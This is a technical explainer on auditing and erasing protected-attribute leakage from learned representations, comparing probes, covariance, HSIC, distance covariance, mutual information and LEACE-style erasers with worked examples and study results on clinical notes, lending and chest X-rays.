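Training a probe on more data can matter as much as making it larger. Suppose a representation has 768 uncorrelated features, and two equal groups differ by one standard deviation on one of them. A simple linear probe could weight each feature by the difference between the group averages in its training data. Its AUROC on new people would be about 0.64 if it were trained on 1,000 people and 0.76 if it were trained on 100,000, because with more data it would give less weight to the 767 irrelevant features. An auditor with a small sample may therefore miss leakage that a company with a large customer database could exploit.

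A linear probe such as logistic regression must also perform at chance on the people used to fit LEACE, so its failure there confirms only that the software worked.

### What covariance does better

Squared covariance needs no training, no validation set and no random starting point, so anyone with the data can reproduce it exactly. It detects only differences between group averages, so the auditor also knows in advance what it will miss. When a neural network fails to predict S, the auditor usually can't tell which patterns the network would have missed.

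Squared covariance can also be more sensitive in small samples, because every person contributes to the estimate, whereas an auditor using the simple linear probe must hold back some people for testing. With the same 768 features, one real difference and 1,000 people for the whole audit, the true squared covariance is about six times the standard error expected under independence, by the figures in the section on scale. A probe trained on 500 of those people and tested on the other 500 would have an AUROC of about 0.60, about four standard errors above chance.

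This advantage disappears if the groups have equal averages. Either a covariance clearly above the shuffled baseline or a successful probe is evidence of leakage, even if the other method detects none.

### Race in vectors made from clinical notes

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether the vectors that a language model computes when summarising hospital stays reveal the race recorded in a patient's file. A hospital might restrict access to patients' notes but store the vectors computed from them, for example for search or monitoring.

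They started with about 239,000 notes and kept all of a patient's notes in the same set. They then sampled equal numbers of notes from five racial groups in each set, so chance accuracy was 20%. This gave 20,000 notes for training the probes, 2,500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. They used a logistic regression and a two-layer neural network as probes, and computed confidence intervals by resampling patients, because notes from the same patient are not independent.

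The researchers' method, SurfaceLoRA, fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B to write summaries while a linear adversary tries to predict race from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, just before it starts writing (a token is a word or part of a word). They examined both this vector and the average of the model's states over all the tokens in the prompt.

| Vector and model | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
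|---|---|---|
| Last token, original model told to be neutral about demographics | 23.4% | 23.3% |
| Last token, ordinary fine-tuning | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| Last token, SurfaceLoRA | 20.3% | 20.6% |
| Average over tokens, SurfaceLoRA | about 32% | 27% to 33% |

SurfaceLoRA brought accuracy on the last-token vector close to chance, but it had started only about three points above it. The confidence interval for the linear probe runs from 18.8% to 21.9%, so it does not exclude leakage of up to two points. Race could still be predicted from the same model's averaged vector about 12 points more often than chance. When Liu and colleagues aimed the adversary at the averaged vector instead, the lowest accuracy they could reach on validation data was 30.8%. An audit of one vector therefore does not show how much another leaks, even when both come from the same model and text.

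The range for the averaged vector covers several versions that use different layers of the model. On at least one, the two-layer probe reached only 27%, while the linear probe never fell below 31.6% on any version. A two-layer network can represent almost anything a linear model can, so its lower score probably reflects how it was trained rather than what the vector contains. Auditors should run simple probes alongside complex ones and report the best result.

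The two-layer probe's accuracy also depended on when training stopped. It was 20.6% for SurfaceLoRA's best version, which came after 1,200 training steps, and 22.8% by step 2,000 of the same run. Liu and colleagues had chosen the earlier version using validation data, so the choice did not bias the test result. A lender that keeps training its encoder after an audit would need to repeat the audit.

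Liu and colleagues also tried XCov, a penalty meant to decorrelate the last-token vector from race during fine-tuning. With it, the linear probe reached 23.1% and the two-layer probe 23.5%, compared with 21.4% and 21.6% for vectors with nothing removed. They conclude that the penalty increased leakage. But the linear probe reached 23.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, so fine-tuning itself may explain much of the increase. With the penalty, a linear probe could still recover some information about race.

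Some of their other comparisons are too close to interpret. After they removed the vectors' main principal components, the linear probe scored 20.5% and the two-layer probe 21.2%. They describe both scores as still above chance, but with 2,500 test notes, random guessing would often score up to 1.6 points above or below 20%.

### A probe with a confidence limit

Luo and colleagues turn a probe into a statistical test of whether a representation is safe to release. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap in positive-decision rates and a confidence level. The method returns a representation only if it passes the test, and otherwise returns none.

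The method holds out part of the data, a tenth of the training set in the experiments, and trains the encoder on the rest. It then trains a separate adversary to predict S from Z. Because the parity gap of yes-or-no decisions is proportional to their absolute covariance with S, the worst possible adversary is the one whose guesses maximise that covariance. The method runs the trained adversary on the held-out data, measures the gap between the groups, and uses Student's t-test to compute a confidence interval for the gap. The representation passes if both ends of the interval are within the chosen limit.

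Suppose the lender sets aside 1,000 people from each group, and the adversary predicts S = 1 for 52% of one group and 48% of the other. The measured gap is 4 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.3 to 7.7 points. The representation would pass with a limit of 8 points but not with a limit of 5. With 10,000 people from each group, the upper end of the interval would fall to about 5.2 points.

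If a representation fails, the method doesn't try another one on the same data, because the stated confidence level would no longer hold.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on Adult Income, a health dataset and census data from California, with 20 training sets for each setting and a confidence level of 90%. The gap stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs, even when the later model's task was to predict the protected attribute. Each of six earlier methods either exceeded the limit in at least 10% of runs or predicted outcomes less accurately. Several of them met the limit on the validation data but exceeded it on the test data.

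A representation can pass the test and still be of little use. When Luo and colleagues required a gap below 3.5 points on Adult Income with 99% confidence, the AUROC for predicting income was at most 0.59. Some settings passed every time with an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. The confidence interval accounts for the limited number of people in the test, but not for the possibility that someone could train a better adversary. As with any probe, the measured gap is a lower limit on the worst case.

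They tried to avoid this assumption by using an upper limit on the mutual information between Z and S, which holds for every possible adversary. On Adult Income, they allowed a gap of 20 points, but the method kept the gap near zero and made income predictions much less accurate. The upper limit was so loose that satisfying it meant removing far more information than the 20-point gap required.

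## Which measures detect dependence that covariance misses?

Several measures are zero only when Z and S are independent, so they can detect patterns that squared covariance misses. Most are covariances or correlations computed after transforming the variables. The earlier example, in which Z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and S = Z², is a convenient test for them.

### HSIC: covariance after a transformation

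The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) replaces Z with a list of new features φ(Z) and S with a list ψ(S). It then adds up the squared covariances between every feature in one list and every feature in the other. The calculation needs only a kernel for each list, such as k(z, z′) = φ(z)ᵀφ(z′), and never the lists themselves. For n people:

1. Fill an n × n table K with the similarities between their representations, and a table L with the similarities between their attributes.
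2. Centre each table by subtracting the row average and the column average from every entry and adding the overall average.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and average the products over all n² cells.

In matrix notation, this is

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / n²,

where H = I − 11ᵀ/n does the centring. If similarity is just the product of centred values, then K = ZZᵀ and L = ssᵀ, and

HSIC = tr(ZZᵀssᵀ) / n² = sᵀZZᵀs / n²,

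which is the squared covariance. Squared covariance is therefore HSIC with linear kernels.

A common nonlinear choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2σ²)), where σ is its width. Take three people with Z = −1, 0 and 1. Their centred values of S are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. If S keeps its linear kernel, HSIC is the sum of K_ij × s_i × s_j over all nine cells, divided by nine. With a width of 1, the similarity is 1 at distance 0, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2, so

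HSIC = (6 − 8 × 0.607 + 2 × 0.135) / 81 ≈ 0.018.

With the linear kernel, the same sum is zero.

Whether HSIC = 0 implies independence depends on the kernel. A kernel is characteristic if the mean of φ(Z) determines the distribution of Z, as it does for the Gaussian kernel. With such a kernel on Z and a binary S, HSIC is zero only under independence. For a numerical attribute such as age, the kernel on S must be characteristic too. The polynomial kernel (1 + zz′)² is not characteristic, because its features are only a constant, Z and Z². It detects the dependence in the three-valued case, with an HSIC of 0.049. But it cannot distinguish a group split evenly between −1 and 1 from a normally distributed group with the same mean and variance.

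### Kernel Fair PLS

De-Diego and colleagues use HSIC to extend Fair PLS to nonlinear components. Each component is a weighted sum of kernel features, t = K̃α, where K̃ is the centred similarity table for the inputs and α contains one weight per person. The weights maximise

αᵀK̃YYᵀK̃α / n² − η αᵀK̃L̃K̃α / n²,

where L̃ is the centred table for S. With linear kernels this is ordinary Fair PLS.

The Kernel Fair PLS penalty equals tᵀL̃t/n², so it uses the component t without further transformation. When S is binary, every kernel gives an L̃ proportional to ssᵀ, so the penalty is a constant times Cov(t, S)². The method can build curved components, but its penalty checks only whether each component has the same average in both groups.

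Suppose a single input X has the three-valued distribution, S = X², and the target is X itself. With a Gaussian kernel, the best first component takes the values −c, 0 and c for some c. This component has zero covariance with S, so no value of η changes it, even though it completely determines S. A stricter penalty would apply a second kernel to t, much as Obliviator applies new nonlinear features to its own output. De-Diego and colleagues report no experiments with the kernel version.

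### How the kernel's width changes the answer

Raising the kernel width σ from 1 to 10 lowers the HSIC of the three-valued case from 0.018 to 0.000004. When σ is much larger than the distances between people's representations, the Gaussian kernel is close to 1 − ‖z − z′‖²/(2σ²). Centring leaves only zᵀz′/σ², so HSIC is roughly the squared covariance divided by σ².

If everyone has a different Z, a very narrow kernel gives each person almost no similarity to anyone else, and the estimate is close to p(1 − p)/n whatever the relationship between Z and S. Shuffling the labels gives the same number, so a permutation test detects no dependence.

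Many researchers set the width to the median distance between people, which is 1 for the three people above. This width works when the groups differ at about the scale of a typical distance, but it can miss finer patterns. An auditor can try several widths, as long as the permutation test repeats the whole search after each shuffle.

### From a kernel value to a decision gap

A lender cannot tell from an HSIC of 0.018 how unequal its approval rates could become. Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, partly address this by relating HSIC to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the two groups' averages of φ(Z). If S has a linear kernel, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² × MMD², just as squared covariance equals p²(1 − p)² times the squared distance between group averages.

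For a Gaussian kernel, MMD/2 is provably the largest parity gap among predictors that make a positive decision with probability (1 + h(Z))/2. Here h is any function built from the kernel with a norm of at most 1.

In the three-valued case, MMD is 0.60 with a kernel width of 1, so no predictor in the class has a gap above 30 percentage points. With a width of 10, the gap is at most 0.4 points. These limits don't apply to a lender that approves everyone with Z² = 1, which has a gap of 100 points, because the norm limit excludes functions that change so sharply. A small MMD therefore limits the gap only for smooth predictors.

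Ni and Huo's main proposal is a kernel measure for equalized odds. Within each group, it averages φ(Z) separately for people with Y = 0 and Y = 1, then weights the two averages by the outcome shares in the group with S = 0. The measure is the distance between the two groups' weighted averages. Using the same weights for both groups removes differences that arise only because their outcome rates differ. When Y is independent of S, the measure equals the MMD.

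However, a value of zero does not guarantee equalized odds, because opposite differences can cancel. Suppose the weights are one half each and Z is a yes-or-no feature. In one group, 20% of people with Y = 0 and 80% of people with Y = 1 have Z = 1, and in the other group these figures are reversed. Each group's weighted average is 50%, so the measure is zero, although the groups differ by 60 percentage points at each outcome. The paper is purely theoretical.

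### Maximal correlation

The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi maximal correlation removes the choice of kernel by searching over all functions:

ρ_max = max Corr(f(Z), g(S)),

where f and g can be any functions with finite, nonzero variance. It is zero exactly when Z and S are independent.

For a binary S, every g(S) is a rescaled and shifted version of S, so only f matters. Let m(Z) = P(S = 1 | Z). The covariance of f(Z) with S equals its covariance with m(Z), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the correlation is largest when f = m. This gives

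ρ_max² = Var(P(S = 1 | Z)) / Var(S).

In the three-valued case, Z determines S, so P(S = 1 | Z) equals S and ρ_max² = 1. For the two bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 3, ρ_max² is 0.31, the share of the variance of S that the best possible probe explains.

Maximal correlation also limits the parity gap of any decision based on Z. The gap is |Cov(Ŷ, S)|/Var(S), so it cannot exceed ρ_max × √(Var(Ŷ)/Var(S)). With equally large groups, the gap is at most ρ_max. The two bell curves have ρ_max = 0.56, and the best rule for guessing the group from Z would produce a gap of 48 percentage points.

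This measure is hard to estimate from a sample. If no two people in the sample have the same Z, some function of Z matches S perfectly in that sample, so the sample value is 1 even if Z and S are independent. Researchers must therefore restrict the functions, for example to those a neural network can learn. This amounts to training a probe, and a low value, like a failed probe, doesn't rule out dependence that other functions could detect.

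### Distance covariance

Distance covariance, published by Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov in 2007, follows the same steps as HSIC but uses tables of distances instead of tables of similarities. It compares the distances between people's representations with the distances between their attributes, so it needs no kernel width.

The three people with Z = −1, 0 and 1 are 1 or 2 apart in Z and 0 or 1 apart in S. The table groups all nine cells by type.

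| Values of Z | Cells | Distance in Z | Centred | Distance in S | Centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 with itself | 2 | 0 | −10/9 | 0 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| 0 with itself | 1 | 0 | −4/9 | 0 | −8/9 | 32/81 |
| 0 with −1 or 1 | 4 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 8/81 |
| −1 with 1 | 2 | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | −2/9 | −16/81 |

The products add up to 72/81, and dividing by nine gives a squared distance covariance of 8/81, or about 0.099. Dividing this by the geometric mean of the corresponding values for Z with itself and S with itself gives a squared distance correlation of 0.32. This is well below 1 even though Z determines S, so it does not measure the share of S that Z reveals.

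Distance covariance also belongs to the HSIC family, with negative distance as the similarity. Squaring the distances before centring gives four times the squared covariance, which is zero here. Ordinary distances detect the dependence because they grow more slowly than squared distances, so positive and negative contributions no longer cancel.

### What happens with many features

That advantage shrinks as representations gain more features. With 768 independent features of variance one, the distance between two random people's representations averages about 39, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Over such a narrow range, distance is almost a linear function of squared distance, so distance covariance behaves much like squared covariance, as does HSIC with a Gaussian kernel whose width is set to the median distance.

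Distance covariance can detect dependence that covariance misses. For two groups, its square is 2p²(1 − p)²(2B − W₁ − W₀), where p is the fraction of people in one group, B is the average distance between representations of people from different groups, and W₁ and W₀ are the average distances within each group.

| Difference between the groups | One feature | Same feature plus 767 irrelevant ones |
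|---|---|---|
| Averages one standard deviation apart | 0.54 | 0.026 |
| Standard deviations of 1 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.0008 |

With one feature, the difference in averages and the difference in spread produce almost the same value. With 768 features, the value for the difference in spread is about a thirtieth of the value for the difference in averages. For 1,000 people in two equal groups, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.004 once the average expected by chance is subtracted, so an auditor would detect the difference in averages and miss the difference in spread. A population value of zero still implies independence, but a small estimate from a representation with many features is only weak evidence against nonlinear patterns confined to a few of them.

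### Mutual information and the parity gap

Mutual information is not a covariance. It compares the joint distribution of Z and S with the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(S; Z) = E[log(p(Z, S) / (p(Z)p(S)))].

In the three-valued case, knowing Z removes all 0.92 bits of uncertainty about S, so the mutual information I(S; Z) is 0.92 bits. Rescaling Z, or applying any other reversible transformation to it, does not change the mutual information.

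Although it is not a covariance, mutual information limits the covariance between all bounded functions of Z and S. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, prove that if f(Z) never exceeds a in absolute value and g(S) never exceeds b, then

I(S; Z) ≥ Cov(f(Z), g(S))² / (2a²b²),

with information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). To apply this to yes-or-no decisions, code both Ŷ and S as −1/2 and 1/2, which leaves their covariance unchanged. Then I ≥ 8 Cov(Ŷ, S)². With two equal groups, the parity gap is four times the absolute covariance, so

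parity gap ≤ √(2I).

One hundredth of a bit is 0.0069 nats, which allows a gap of up to 12 points. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, the lender would need to keep the mutual information below 0.0018 bits.

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, prove a bound for groups of any size. If Δ is the parity gap, then

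I(S; Z) ≥ (1 − p) f(pΔ) + p f((1 − p)Δ),

where f(V) is about V²/2 for small V. With equal groups and small gaps, the right-hand side is about Δ²/8, so a given amount of information allows a gap twice as large as under the formula above. Their proof loses this factor of two by limiting the gap with the total difference between the groups' distributions, when the largest possible gap is half that total.

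For more than two groups, the bound becomes f(αΔ), where α is the smallest group's share of the population and Δ is the gap. If α is 2%, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points requires mutual information below about 0.000002 nats.

### Why mutual information is hard to estimate

The definition requires the probability of every possible Z, which an auditor cannot estimate for long vectors. Dividing each of ten features into ten bins already produces ten billion cells. Almost every occupied cell would contain only one person, so Z would appear to determine S even if the two were independent.

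A probe's log loss gives only a lower limit on the information a representation contains about the attribute. Gupta and colleagues point out that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower limit, whereas a guarantee needs an upper one. They found that probes trained directly on some adversarial representations failed to predict the attribute, but probes no more complex than the original adversary succeeded after each feature was standardised. Rescaling adds no information, so the original representations already contained information about the attribute.

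Their own method starts from an identity. If an encoder computes Z from the input X and independent noise, then

I(S; Z) = I(X; Z) − I(X; Z | S).

They overestimate the first term by comparing the distribution of each person's Z with a fixed bell curve. They underestimate the second by testing how well a model can match a person's input to the right representation among those of people in the same group. Subtracting the second estimate from the first therefore gives an upper limit on I(S; Z). In most experiments, however, they doubled the second term because this worked better, so the result is no longer an upper limit.

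They tested the method on Adult Income, with sex as the attribute, and on Heritage Health, a set of patient records with nine age groups. They trained small neural networks on each representation and recorded the average accuracy and the largest parity gap over five runs. Their summary score is higher when accuracy is high at low parity gaps, and its maximum is 1. Their method scored 0.31 on Adult Income and 0.32 on Heritage Health. The best of five earlier methods scored 0.25 and 0.20, and the three adversarial ones scored at most 0.16 on either dataset.

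### FairDisCo: comparing densities

Liu, Li and colleagues avoid estimating mutual information by using a measure they call distance covariance. It differs from the pairwise-distance statistic above. For two groups, it is

2p²(1 − p)² ∫ (p(z | S = 1) − p(z | S = 0))² dz,

which replaces the squared difference between averages with the squared difference between whole densities. With a sum in place of the integral, the three-valued case gives 0.15.

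The FairDisCo method represents each person as a narrow Gaussian distribution instead of a point. The integral then has an exact formula based on how much each pair of distributions overlaps. This overlap acts as a Gaussian kernel whose width the encoder controls.

This measure depends heavily on scale. Suppose Z is spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 in one group and from −1,000 to 0 in another of equal size. The sign of Z reveals the group, but the measure is only 0.00025 because both densities are low. FairDisCo discourages such large scales with a separate term that keeps the encoded distributions close to a standard normal distribution. An auditor comparing unrelated encoders would not have this safeguard against differences in scale.

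Liu, Li and colleagues trained representations with eight features on Adult Income (45,222 people, with sex as the attribute) and Heritage Health (115,143 records, with age over 75 as the attribute). They then trained random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict the outcome and the attribute. On Adult Income, FairDisCo reached a parity gap of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.503 for sex. At this near-perfect fairness, it predicted income 13.5% to 14.9% better than the two strongest competitors, both of which limit mutual information. On Heritage Health, every method had a parity gap below 0.002, probably because age was only weakly related to the outcome, which makes the dataset a weak test of parity.

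FairDisCo's measure had a correlation of 0.89 with an estimate of mutual information across penalty strengths. This supports using the measure to compare versions of one encoder, but it does not show that a particular value limits how large the parity gap can be.

### Several attributes at once

Checking attributes separately can miss unfairness towards combinations of them, a problem called fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a lender approves all Black women and all white men and refuses everyone else, and the four groups are equally large. The lender approves half of each race and half of each sex, so its decisions have zero covariance with either race or sex. An auditor must treat the combination as the attribute to detect the pattern, either with a column for each of the four groups or with a nonlinear kernel on S.

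*Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (Liu, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) introduces FairCOCCO, a kernel measure of the dependence between a model's predictions and all the protected attributes together. It divides the covariance of the transformed variables by their variation, as a correlation does, and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. This makes scores easier to compare across tasks, but full dependence does not always produce 1. For the three-valued Z and two-valued S, the definition gives 0.71 rather than 1 because the variables have different numbers of values.

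They added this score as a penalty when training neural networks and ran each experiment ten times. The version in the table measures dependence among people with the same outcome.

| Dataset | Joint score, ordinary network → FairCOCCO | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| KDD-Census | 0.18 → 0.02 | Accuracy 95% → 94% |
| Credit Card | 0.13 → 0.01 | Accuracy 82% → 81% |
| Communities and Crimes | 0.27 → 0.11 | Squared error 0.22 → 0.63 |
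| Students | 0.16 → 0.14 | Squared error 0.25 → 0.29 |

A falling score is weak evidence that dependence has fallen, because training penalised the score directly. Liu, van Breugel and colleagues also split each attribute at its median and compared the true-positive rates of the two halves. For age in KDD-Census, the difference between those rates fell from 0.24 to 0.01. On Communities and Crimes, the joint score fell by more than half, but the prediction error almost tripled.

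The FairCOCCO paper compared its method with two others, one penalising maximal correlation and the other mutual information. FairCOCCO had lower joint scores than either on the first three datasets in the table. Neither competitor was designed for several attributes, so the paper gave each a separate penalty per attribute. The comparison is therefore better evidence for penalising attributes jointly than for any particular measure.

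FairCOCCO's advantage was less consistent with a single binary attribute. On Adult Income, it cut the gap in true-positive rates from 0.19 to 0.04 at 83% accuracy. The paper describes FairCOCCO's gap as the smallest on every dataset except one about drug use, but its Adult Income results include an older method with a gap of 0.01 at 81% accuracy. On German Credit, the gap fell from 0.11 to 0.02, but the standard deviations (0.35 and 0.09) are too large to establish an improvement.

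*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) uses the pairwise-distance version of distance covariance for the same purpose. One of its two penalties uses the distance covariance between the predictions and a single vector containing all the attributes. The other uses joint distance covariance, an extension that measures mutual dependence among several variables.

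On the COMPAS dataset, penalising only the dependence on whether a defendant was white narrowed the difference in predicted reoffending between white and non-white defendants, but differences between men and women and among finer ethnic groups remained. Penalising dependence on sex and detailed ethnicity together made predictions similar across combinations of sex and ethnicity as well.

Joining attributes into one vector brings back the problem of units. If age is in years and sex is 0 or 1, a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old of the same sex are 30 units apart, while a man and a woman of the same age are one unit apart. The distances mostly reflect age unless the analyst rescales the attributes.

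### Cost and interpretation

HSIC and distance covariance compare every pair of people, so doubling the sample quadruples the computation. For the 48,842 people in Adult Income, a full similarity table has 2.4 billion entries and needs about 19 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. FairCOCCO also inverts matrices of this size, so its running time grows with the cube of the sample size, although it uses approximations and small batches to reduce this. FairDisCo compares pairs only within each training batch.

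The table summarises the measures. Its last column refers to population values, and an auditor needs a shuffled baseline to interpret a sample estimate.

| Measure | Value for S = Z² | What it detects | Cost | What zero means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared covariance | 0 | Differences in feature averages | Grows with n | Equal group averages |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel | 0.018 at width 1 | Any dependence, but weakly if the width is unsuitable | Grows with n² | Independence |
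| FairCOCCO score | 0.71 | Any dependence, including on combined attributes | Grows with n³ without approximations | Independence |
| Maximal correlation, squared | 1 | Any dependence | Requires the best possible probe | Independence |
| Distance covariance, squared | 0.099 | Any dependence, but mainly differences in averages when there are many features | Grows with n² | Independence |
| FairDisCo's measure | 0.15 | Any dependence, but weakly if Z is widely spread | Grows with the square of the batch size | Independence |
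| Mutual information | 0.92 bits | Any dependence | No reliable general method for long vectors | Independence |
| Ni and Huo's measure | Requires Y | Differences in outcome-weighted averages of φ(Z) | Grows with n² | Equal weighted distributions, which equalized odds requires but which do not guarantee it |

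## Can the overall value be zero while the attribute leaks among people with the same outcome?

Yes, because squared covariance compares everyone with S = 1 to everyone with S = 0, whatever their outcomes. The value can be zero even if the representation separates the groups among people who repaid, or among people who did not. This leakage matters to anyone who wants equalized odds or whose data may reach people who already know the outcomes.

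### What the outcome reveals by itself

If men repay more often than women, anyone who learns that an applicant repaid can guess the applicant's sex a little better, without seeing Z. He et al. call this imputation and distinguish it from what Z reveals about sex beyond what Y already does.

Let β be the share of people with Y = 1 in the group S = 1, minus the same share in the group S = 0. An attacker who knows only Y can predict S with an AUROC of at most

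1/2 + |β|/2.

The six applicants' repayment rates are 1/2 and 3/4, so this ceiling is 0.625. He and colleagues prove that if Z has no within-outcome leakage, no score computed from Z can exceed the ceiling. If a probe exceeds it, Z therefore has within-outcome leakage. Z may still leak when a probe stays below the ceiling, because the probe may rank people with the same outcome well and people with different outcomes badly.

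### Splitting the overall covariance

Suppose Y is binary, and let q be the share of people with Y = 1. Among people with outcome y, let ρ_y be the share with S = 1, m_y the average of a feature Z, and c_y the covariance of Z with S. By the definition of covariance, the average of ZS among these people is c_y + m_yρ_y. Averaging over both outcomes gives

E[ZS] = (1 − q)(c₀ + m₀ρ₀) + q(c₁ + m₁ρ₁).

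The overall averages are E[Z] = (1 − q)m₀ + qm₁ and E[S] = (1 − q)ρ₀ + qρ₁. Subtracting their product and collecting terms leaves

Cov(Z, S) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

This is the law of total covariance for a binary Y. The terms with c₀ and c₁ are the within-outcome covariances, weighted by how common each outcome is. The remaining term is nonzero when the feature's average differs between outcomes and S is more common with one outcome than the other. The table applies the formula to the six applicants.

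| | Z₁ | Z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with S, the four who repaid | −0.438 | 0.125 |
| Covariance with S, the two who did not | −0.750 | 0 |
| Weighted within-outcome part | −0.542 | 0.083 |
| Part due to repayment | −0.125 | −0.083 |
| Overall covariance | −0.667 | 0 |

Z₂ is independent of S across all six applicants, but only because the two parts cancel. Among those who repaid, the applicant with S = 1 has a Z₂ of 2 and the others average 1.33. Anyone who knows that an applicant repaid and has a Z₂ of 0 can conclude that S = 0.

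Equalising the group averages can even create leakage among people with the same outcome. Suppose the groups are equally large, and 40% of people with S = 1 repay, compared with 60% of the others. The representation is Z = Y, so it reveals nothing about S beyond repayment. Its covariance with S is 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05. The lender brings the covariance to zero by adding 0.2 to Z for everyone with S = 1.

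| Y | S | Share of people | Z before | Z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Both groups now average 0.6, so the overall covariance is zero. Within each outcome, the covariance has risen from 0 to 0.048, and the part due to repayment is −0.048. Among people who repaid, Z is 1.2 for one group and 1 for the other, so it identifies S exactly. (A nonlinear model could also read S from these four values without knowing Y.)

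The same algebra applies if an analyst groups people by something other than the outcome. In *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) cite Berkeley's graduate division, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973. Within departments, the data showed a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that admitted few people. They add that departments can also treat men and women unequally when the overall admission rates are equal.

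### When full independence is not enough

An example from He and colleagues shows that measures of general dependence can also miss leakage among people with the same outcome. Suppose half of all applicants repay, half have S = 1, and repayment is independent of S. Let Z be the exclusive-or of Y and S, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

Half of the people with Z = 1 have S = 1, and so do half of the people with Z = 0, so Z is independent of S and their mutual information is zero. But Z equals S among people who did not repay and 1 − S among people who did, so anyone who knows Y can work out S from Z with certainty. The within-outcome covariances are 0.25 and −0.25, which average to zero.

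A lender learns Y once a loan ends, and credit bureaus may record it too. In this example, neither Z nor Y alone reveals anything about S, but someone who has both can identify the group. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it covers only models that see Z without Y.

### Why the covariance cannot be zero both ways

In the exclusive-or case, leakage remains by construction. When Y and S are associated, some leakage is unavoidable in any representation that has zero overall covariance and still predicts Y linearly. Setting the overall covariance to zero in the law of total covariance gives

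(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ = −q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

If Y and S are associated, ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ. If Z keeps a linear signal for Y, then m₁ and m₀ differ for at least one feature. The right-hand side is then nonzero for that feature, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. He and colleagues draw this conclusion for linear erasure in general. (Their paper writes E for the representation, W for the outcome and Z for the attribute.)

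They also give a version for full independence, which researchers on fair classification already knew. If Z is independent of S but Y is not, any score computed from Z that helps predict Y must depend on S among people with the same outcome.

Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of people who will repay and 20% of people who will not, in both groups. If the groups' repayment rates are 40% and 60%, it approves 44% of one group and 56% of the other. To close the 12-point gap without making the model useless, the lender must treat people with the same outcome differently depending on their group. Ni and Huo prove a related inequality for whole representations. If outcome rates differ between groups, a representation that nearly satisfies their kernel version of equalized odds and still predicts Y must allow some predictor to violate demographic parity.

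Ritov and colleagues think disparities rarely cancel out on average in practice. That is reasonable for unedited data, but an eraser or a strong penalty on overall covariance forces the parts to cancel. This may help explain why error rates on the Dutch census data became so much less equal when Parikh and colleagues removed the attribute.

Cancellation makes some pairs of people harder to rank correctly. Suppose a linear score separates the two outcomes by the same distance d in each group. Zero covariance then requires a shift of |β|d between the groups. In the lending example, people with S = 1 move up relative to others with the same outcome, so the score becomes worse at ranking a person with S = 0 who repays above a person with S = 1 who does not. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the AUROC within each group is 0.80 and |β| is 0.77, the AUROC for these pairs is only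 0.58. The score becomes better at ranking a person with S = 1 who repays above a person with S = 0 who does not, but such pairs are less common because they run against the association between S and repayment.

### An eraser that works within outcomes

He and colleagues propose a different target. Their method, task-conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, uses the LEACE map but removes the directions of the two within-outcome covariances instead of the direction of the overall covariance. The developer needs labels for Y and S to fit it, but not to apply it to new people. On the fitting data, both within-outcome covariances become zero, and what remains is

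Cov(Z, S) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(Z, Y).

The overall covariance is therefore nonzero whenever Y and S are associated and Z keeps a linear signal for Y. An auditor who checked only squared covariance would conclude that the method had failed.

TC-LEACE can remove two dimensions where LEACE removes one. For the six applicants, the within-outcome covariances point in different directions and Z has only two features, so TC-LEACE would give everyone the same vector. Losing two dimensions usually matters much less when Z has hundreds of features.

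### Chest X-rays and chest tubes

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The outcome was pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. A tube reveals part of a patient's treatment history, which a hospital sharing data for diagnosis might want to hide. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so β was 0.77.

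They turned the images into vectors with RAD-DINO and trained attackers to detect the tube, choosing between logistic regression and a neural network. In the within-diagnosis rows of the table, the attacker was also given the diagnosis, and the AUROC compares only patients with the same diagnosis. All results are for patients whose images were not used to fit the eraser.

| AUROC | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
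|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

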